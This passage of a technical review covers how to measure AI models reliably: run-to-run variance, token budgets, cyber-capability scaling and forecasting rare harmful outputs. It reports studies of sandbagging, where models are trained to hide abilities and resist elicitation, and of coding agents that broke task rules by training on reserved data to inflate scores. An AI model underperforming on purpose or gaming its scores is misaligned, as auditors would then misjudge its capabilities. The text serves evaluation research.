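The shortfall matters little for a single score on 100 questions, where the margin is plus or minus 10 points. The objection is stronger for small tests with grouped questions or paired comparisons, where only the Bayesian methods reached the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the normal approximation works for tests with thousands of questions.

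Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, take the Bayesian approach further. Their framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, is meant for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 results each, as can happen when one agent task costs hundreds of dollars. Its main technique is partial pooling. For a model tested in several domains, such as coding and reasoning, a simplified version looks like this:

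- The number of passes in domain j follows a binomial distribution with pass rate pⱼ.
- The log-odds of pⱼ, ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)), equal dⱼ.
- The values of dⱼ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

The program estimates μ, τ and every dⱼ together. The estimate for a domain with thousands of results stays close to that domain's own average, while the estimate for a domain with only a few results moves towards those of the other domains. This makes the estimates more precise if the domains are similar. But if a model is weak in most sciences and unusually capable in virology, an estimate based on a handful of virology results will move towards the low average, and the auditor could miss the model's capability in virology.

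Pooling can also change what an overall score means. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, where it scored 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored 84%. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. Their method gave an overall score midway between the two domain scores. Which figure to use depends on how much weight coding deserves, which cannot be determined from the data.

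*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with three simpler ones. On an agent benchmark, the approach's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. Pooling produces this stability partly by design, and greater stability does not prove that the estimates were closer to the truth.

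Auditors should also ignore the rule in *HiBayES* that treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with only ten results could have an interval from 25% to 75%, and would then count as equivalent to almost any model scoring near 50%.

Conventional statistical methods are also an option for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that uses them, though it describes Bayesian methods as more principled when there is little data.

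### 60,000 attempts by coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results, and tested each combination at its recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

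The gap between a set-up's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some examples:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

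A developer who reports a rise from 31% to 33% after one run of each version may therefore have measured only noise.

At temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs stayed the same or rose in all six pairs of set-ups, and DeepSWE-preview's average score fell by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding, parallel computation, hardware, and batching in the software that runs the model. They also attribute it to the agent's environment, where a tool may respond differently or at a different time.

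These small differences grow in agents because each step depends on the earlier ones. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, two runs on the same problem typically diverged at the fifth token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the run. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. One then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The other planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

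Repeated attempts also show whether an average comes from a few reliable successes or many unreliable ones. If an agent solves a problem in c of m runs, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

and the chance that all k succeed is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging over the 500 problems gives the agent's score. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five, and 15.5% in all five. The stronger Devstral-2 with nano-agent scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent can ever do something dangerous needs the middle figure, while one who wants to know whether users can rely on it needs the last.

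The agent DeepSWE-preview nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others, so repeating those problems adds little information. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them in at least one of five attempts and fewer than 1% in all five. The actual figures are much closer together.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many full runs it takes to tell two agents apart. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference in score, each agent needs

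n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (σ/Δ)² runs.

At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 9 runs, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 36. For a 1-point difference, the steadiest set-up would need 8 runs and the most variable would need 51. Each run covers 500 problems, so 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per agent, or about 7.7 billion tokens at the study's average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt.

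These numbers apply only to accuracy on this benchmark, because the calculation keeps its 500 problems fixed. Suppose the gap between two agents' chances of success has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems. The choice of problems then contributes a standard error of 0.9 points, so the auditor could not reliably detect a difference in accuracy on such problems in general if it were smaller than about 2.5 points, however many runs each agent made.

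Newer and larger models also vary between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 106 long office tasks in business software and awarded partial credit. For four recent models, the best of three attempts scored roughly 8 points higher than a single attempt, a gain that would not appear if the models performed the same way every time.

### The same job 52 times

An auditor may care about one task instead of an average over hundreds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored the result by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. The AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran every pairing 52 times.

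The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent and model pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the largest difference between agents would take an estimated 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. These estimates use differences observed in the same data, so they illustrate the scale of testing needed and are not a general requirement.

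A larger version of one model improved the average by 0.0091, a difference that was clear after 52 runs per agent. But if the auditor had run each version only once, the smaller model would have done better 28% of the time.

Finding a good result takes far fewer runs than ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the task's rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, for example by training on data reserved for checking the program, including the seven runs with the highest scores. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. An auditor who reports the best score therefore has to check how the agent achieved it.

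All 52 runs used flights from the same year for the final score, so repeating the test did not show how well the improvements would last. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained.

### Variation from the prompt and the grader

An auditor who repeats one prompt also cannot see how much the score depends on the prompt's wording. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, capitalization or the order of examples shifted scores substantially, although the meaning stayed the same.

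Qiu measured a related effect using GSM-Symbolic, which creates versions of a maths problem by changing details such as names and numbers while keeping its structure. A small maths model answered each version 64 times. Differences between problems explained about three quarters of the variation in its success rates, and differences between versions of the same problem explained most of the rest. Some of the differences between versions may reflect harder arithmetic instead of wording. An auditor who asked only one version of a problem 64 times would not have detected these differences.

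Auditors can average out the effect of wording without extra queries by writing several versions of the instructions and assigning one to each question at random. If a change of wording typically moves the whole score by 3 points, using nine versions reduces that error to about 1 point, while asking more questions with a single version does not reduce it at all.

A different grader or marking rule can also change the result, even when the model's answers stay the same. Earlier evidence showed that verdicts vary more between judge models than between repeated gradings by one judge. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted the rule-breaking runs in the flight study as valid, the typical standard deviation between runs rose from 0.0107 to 0.0133 and the top score rose by 0.06, but the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages hardly changed. They also considered a simple automatic check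 for rule-breaking, which would have rejected two valid runs and missed two that had trained on the reserved data.

*Skewed Score* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a statistical framework for automatic graders. The framework fits a regression to the grades and gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. An auditor can collect the data for this analysis without new queries to the audited model by sending some of the saved answers to a second grader.

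Repeating a test also cannot fix a token limit that is too low for the agent to finish, or show which version of the model the provider will serve next month.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If new questions are free, the best use of a fixed number of queries is to ask each question once. With a total of B queries, n is B/K, and the variance of the score becomes (K × V + E)/B, which rises with every repeat. For 1,000 queries and Miller's values of V and E:

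| Questions | Times each is asked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |

New questions are often expensive, though, because someone has to write and check them. Let q be the cost of preparing a question and c the cost of one attempt at it. The total cost is n(q + Kc), and the variance for a given budget is smallest when

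K = √((E/V) × (q/c)).

Suppose a question costs $20 to prepare and $5 to run, and E is twice V. Then K is √8, or about 3. A budget of $3,500 pays for 100 questions with three attempts each, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The same budget gives 4.2 points with 140 questions attempted once each, or 4.5 points with 50 questions attempted ten times each.

An auditor can apply this as follows:

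1. Decide whether the score describes only the questions in the test. If it does, ask all of them and spend the rest of the budget on repeats.
2. Otherwise, ask a pilot sample of about 100 questions twice each. If p is the pass rate and d the share of questions with one pass and one failure, E is about d/2 and V is about p(1 − p) − d/2.
3. If suitable questions are available at no extra cost, ask each one once. If they cost money to prepare, use the formula for K and round to a whole number.
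4. If no more questions are available, repeat the existing ones until E/K is about a quarter of V. At that point, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only about another 10%.
5. Take the questions from as many sources as possible, vary the wording of the instructions, and keep some money for a second grader.

For a comparison between two models, W replaces V and E₁ + E₂ replaces E. Pairing makes W smaller, so the best number of repeats is often higher than for a single score.

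The results for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym show how quickly repeats can stop helping. Its average score and the variation between its runs imply that V and E are both about 0.11. One run through the 500 problems estimates performance on similar problems with a standard error of 2.1 points. Five runs reduce this to 1.65 points and 36 runs to 1.52, so the last 31 runs, or 15,500 attempts, reduce the standard error by only 0.13 points.

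## Experiments that raise the budget for finding a capability

Too small a budget makes an average score imprecise, but it makes an estimate of the most a model can do too low, and repeating the test doesn't correct this. Suppose a model needs about 12 million tokens to break into a particular network and the auditor stops every attempt at 2.5 million. The model will fail every time, even in 1,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 failures put its success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attempts of that length, and an attacker who lets the model run longer might succeed on the first try.

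Readers of published scores often cannot tell whether a token limit applied. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 papers, developers' reports and leaderboards and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An auditor can use a token budget for one long attempt (serial scaling) or divide it among several independent ones (parallel scaling). If a short attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten of them have an 89% chance of at least one success. But if each attempt is too short to complete the task, its chance of success is close to zero and ten attempts are hardly better than one.

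Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a task varies little, on a logarithmic scale, between successful attempts. Suppose a task typically takes 20 million tokens, give or take a factor of two. One attempt of 20 million tokens succeeds about half the time. Ten attempts of 2 million tokens use the same total, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.5%.

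A long attempt eventually exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Evaluators handle this with compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary and continues.

### Seven benchmarks at higher caps

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The combined results covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model learned after each answer whether it was correct, rather than only that it had been saved. The cybersecurity tests always gave feedback.

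A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The attempt ended when the tokens ran out or the model kept giving equivalent answers. If the model received feedback, the attempt also ended at the first correct answer. An attempt counted as a success once any of its answers was correct. The capability curve plots the share of attempts that had succeeded against the number of tokens used.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap | Average gain |
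|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

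The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The two results are compatible because most of the improvement came before the upper end of the usual budget range.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelling off if its slope at the cap was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the institute's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where a model has to exploit a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off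 earlier than most of the newer ones. Results were mixed on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Splitting the budget helped far more on some benchmarks than on others. At the tested cap, using ten shorter attempts instead of one raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only about three percentage points and appeared only near the cap. For three newer models, ten short attempts at FrontierMath did worse than a single long one.

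Grading errors may explain much of the largest gain from splitting, from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. An automated judge marked the answers, and the differences between its scores and the consensus of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale with a maximum of 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go in both directions. The errors would cancel in an average, but ten attempts count as a success if any one of them scores above 0.38, so one overly generous mark can be enough. If every answer deserved 0.20 and the errors were independent, a single answer would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 92% of the time. The errors were partly shared between answers to the same question, which makes the effect smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the judge wrongly passed only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

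### What newer models did with more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into reach (which tasks a model solves at least twice in repeated attempts), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes). Reach grew on all six benchmarks they analysed. The newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty within reach. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was under four points. Reliability improved everywhere except on HealthBench.

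Efficiency improved on only four of the six. It improved most on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many.

Newer models gain most from a high cap, so keeping an old cap can hide part of the difference between generations. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly found, in a separate analysis, that performance levelled off in every release period but the largest useful budget grew over time. According to AISI, however, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

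A model that uses more tokens is not necessarily more capable. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

The clearest evidence that ordinary token caps are too low comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

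Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

A curve like this can arise even if each task has a fairly sharp threshold. When the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the budget brings about the same number of new tasks within reach. AISI's July analysis links the thresholds to how long a task takes a person. It covered 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved it and compared that number with the time T that a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

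tokens needed ≈ c × Tᵃ,

where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. Under a cap of B tokens, the longest task an agent can finish is

T = (B/c)^(1/a).

If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens and token use is proportional to task length, a cap of 2.5 million tokens cuts off every task longer than two and a half hours. A cap of 50 million raises the limit to 50 hours. Real tasks vary widely around this trend, but long ones still tend to hit the cap first. The model then looks incapable of long tasks when it has only run out of tokens.

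AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This implies roughly a thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour, while the fitted law with an exponent of 1 gives only a 60-fold increase. The rule is therefore no basis for setting a cap.

A rising token count also doesn't always mean that a model is using more tokens for the same amount of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes. Agents may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. The power law mostly describes the first cause.

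The clearest case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### From two hours to fourteen

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. The usual way to estimate one is to fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

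ln(P/(1 − P)) = u − w × ln(T).

P is the chance of success, and u and w are estimated from the results. Setting P to 0.8 makes the left side ln 4, so the horizon is exp((u − ln 4)/w).

When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14. For one recent model it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

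The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* listed the suite's longest task as 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the suite. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because models succeeded so often without it that their horizons became impossible to calculate. The July estimates use a statistical penalty, which can keep a horizon finite but also affects its value.

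The same page shows why one cap can affect models very differently. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed. A two-hour horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and some of the shorter ones may be hard for reasons other than length, so the best models can still complete some tasks longer than two hours.

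### What can make a curve misleading

In real use, a model may not be told whether its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers after the first raised success by 25.2 points with such feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because a correct answer counted at any stage, even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

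*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks agents to organise scattered information, clearly shows how much an answer key helps in choosing among repeated runs. GPT-5.6 Terra's best run out of three scored 4.5 points above its average, but identifying that run required the answer key. Combining the three runs by consensus or majority vote used three times as many tokens and changed the average by half a point or less. Higher reasoning effort didn't help either.

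Whether an auditor should give feedback depends on the threat. Someone attacking a network usually knows when they have got in, and a programmer can run the code to see if it works. Someone using a model to plan a difficult laboratory procedure may wait weeks to learn whether the advice was right, so a curve measured with instant feedback would overstate what they could achieve.

Small test sets also leave a wide margin of error. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and five attempts at each, one success raises the score by 1.7 percentage points, so a single success in the second half of the token budget is enough to classify a model as still improving. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, it takes two. The Last Ones is a single task, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The 95% Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, so even the ranking of the two models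 is uncertain.

A flat curve must be interpreted as carefully as a rising one. It may show a real limit. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its tests with 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the 11th step of The Last Ones, then stalled. In *SkillGenBench* (2026), where models write reusable instructions for agents, success rose steeply up to about 16,000 to 24,000 tokens and hardly changed between 64,000 and 128,000. Models plateaued at different success rates.

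But a curve also flattens when attempts stop early. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsolved attempts ended with tokens left because the model was repeating itself. A different prompt or a fresh start might have led some of them to a new approach. On Terminal-Bench, more than a third of the unsolved attempts ran out of tokens, so those failures are weaker evidence of the model's limits. A curve can also flatten because the test has no harder tasks left.

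The way evaluators draw the curve can also affect its shape. McFadyen and colleagues took the score at 1 million tokens from attempts allowed to continue to 5 million or more. METR (2026) points out that this matches a separate test at 1 million only if the agent would have worked the same way under both limits. An agent that knows its budget might plan differently when the budget is smaller, as a person does with a day rather than a week to finish a job. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

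### How large a budget is informative?

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it proposes to find by checking whether a model has stopped getting further with more compute. A low score on a test run above that budget would be evidence of low ability, but a low score on a smaller budget may only reflect the compute limit.

An auditor can confirm that reach has stopped rising only by testing a larger budget than the one that turns out to be sufficient. The check also needs enough tasks. Suppose 30 tasks remain unsolved at 25 million tokens, and doubling the budget solves none of them. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, doubling the budget could still solve nearly 10% of similar tasks, which is a lot if those tasks involve serious attacks.

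There may also be no such budget. METR notes that a score at the plateau is undefined for a curve that never levels off. In that case an auditor can report the slope at the highest budget tested, or the budget a model needs to reach a chosen score. Both are more useful than a bare maximum. And because newer models can use more tokens, an auditor has to check the minimum again for each generation. (The next section takes up attempts to predict expensive results from cheap runs.)

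Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the token cap is too low for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that still fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost, but a poor guide to the most a model can do. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed within 10 million tokens and another eight within 50 million. If failed attempts use their whole budget, the higher cap raises average token use per success from at most 50 million to more than 125 million, but it also reveals eight successes that the lower cap would miss.

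An auditor can offset some of the extra queries by repeating tasks fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a program that stops repeating a task, or a group of tasks, once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without noticeably altering the scores. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, since a single success may be what the auditor is looking for, so the program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It sets only the number of attempts, so the auditor still has to choose how long each one should be.

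### What more tokens may not buy

All the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment worked within one simple agent program, so their scores are a lower bound on what better tools could elicit. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) held the token budget fixed and changed how Claude Sonnet 4 used it on 15 hard coding tasks:

| Tokens | Reasoning only | Several independent answers | Revising after feedback |
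|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 73% | 78% | 93% |

At 20,000 tokens, the model passed at least 97.8% of the time with every method that let it revise its work after feedback, while the other two methods levelled off well below 100%. An auditor who tried only independent answers would have seen no improvement between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. With only 15 tasks, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap at 5,000 tokens is large.

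More elaborate agent designs can raise or lower performance, depending on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Google Research compared 180 agent designs and found that a central coordinator improved performance by 80.9% on tasks that divide into parallel parts, such as financial reasoning. On tasks where each step depends on the last, every design with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. An auditor therefore needs to try more than one design before treating a low score as the model's limit.

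Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, can uncover abilities that prompts miss. Researchers test this by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then trying to recover the ability without the password. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison on such models found fine-tuning methods generally the most effective.

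The hardest case is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. If it does so on every attempt, its score stays flat as the auditor adds tokens and repeats, just as it would at a real capability limit. Even an auditor who tests for the minimum informative budget would then wrongly conclude that the budget was large enough.

Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid good answers on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on others. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to the more successful attempts. In one common version, the training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average for the group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails equally, every difference is zero and the model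 learns nothing. The models resisted this training. Showing them examples of good work, so that they no longer had to find it themselves, quickly restored the ability.

Researchers had built models to underperform, and monitors could detect them by reading their reasoning or by watching only their actions. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about deliberately underperforming when they had enough information about their training, but Jang and colleagues found that the models were less inclined to act on such plans than they were able to devise them.

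*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how to test a detection method fairly. One team prepares some models that underperform and some that do not, and another team tries to tell them apart. Each underperforming model must score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password, which shows that it still has the ability. The first team can also make the other models look suspicious, so a method that flags every weak model will fail. A black-box auditor can prompt and sample the models in such a game, but cannot fine-tune them unless the provider offers fine-tuning.

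## Tests of whether a small sample predicts a larger one

An auditor who cannot run a large test may be able to forecast its result from a small one. The 3/n rule counts only failures and ignores how close the model came to failing. If near-failures follow a regular pattern as the sample grows, an auditor can measure that pattern in a small sample and extrapolate it to a larger one. Researchers check such forecasts by collecting a large set of results, using a small part to predict the rest, and comparing the prediction with the actual results.

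### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, although one test would almost certainly record a pass. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest values, so the method looks only at those:

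1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would reach each one. With 1,000 queries, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × s + b.
5. Set the share to 1/n. The score that one query in n should reach is then −(ln n + b)/a.

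Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and this plot is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 100. Between the two, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6 while the queries become ten times rarer. If −ln p keeps halving with every further factor of ten, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3, even though no query in the sample exceeded 1 in 100.

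Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 500,000. The comparison method fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Converted from powers of ten, the average errors were:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
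|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

A few very bad misses raise the average in the first row, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The line method gave too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so it usually overestimated, which is the more cautious error.

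The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The queries were 100,000 sets of standing instructions for the model. Forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases where an auditor most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action.

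Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a worse result with real users' prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations to forecast the highest probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

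Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors partly to the line, which may bend beyond the sample, and partly to rare kinds of input, which the sample may miss. In one of their artificial tests, 0.32% of the prompts were of an unusually risky kind. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues had generated all the requests about a given substance from a single instruction, which probably made them more alike than real prompts are. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which an outside auditor cannot do.

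### What the forecast costs an outsider

For most of their results, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful answer for each substance and computed the probability that the model would give exactly that answer, which takes a single pass through the model. To do this, an outside auditor needs an API that returns the probability of text they supply. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI returns no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never returned any, and Google returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting none from the newer models.

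The alternative is to repeat each query and count how often the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting 100 answers to each query, or 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. The forecasts remained useful, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above one half. But testing 1,000 queries this way requires 100,000 calls at 100 answers each, or 500,000 calls at 500 answers each.

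Counting also fails when the behaviour is rare. In the example above, the tenth-riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. An auditor who repeated it 100 times would see no failures 99% of the time, and so would have no tenth point for the line. Seeing about ten failures would take 100,000 repeats of that query alone. Jones and colleagues suggest saving calls by dropping queries that look unlikely to reach the top ten, but an auditor who has seen only zeros has no basis for choosing which to drop.

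An auditor with 100,000 calls could send 100,000 different queries once each instead of repeating 1,000 queries. The fraction that fail would estimate how often such queries fail, without extrapolation. Repeating 1,000 queries makes more sense when new queries are hard to write, when the auditor wants to find the riskiest query, or when the deployment will handle far more than 100,000 queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that ordinary rewordings of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. The paper used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The split was random, so both parts contained versions of the same 309 requests. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings than for new subjects.

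### Predicting many attempts from a few

Users can also send the same request many times, so an auditor who has tried each prompt 100 times may want to know what share of the prompts would produce a harmful answer at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Extrapolating from the average success rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour 1% of the time and another never does, so the average rate is 0.5%. If both prompts had that rate, the expected share that had produced the behaviour after k attempts each would be 1 − 0.995ᵏ. The correct figure is half of 1 − 0.99ᵏ, because the second prompt never produces the behaviour.

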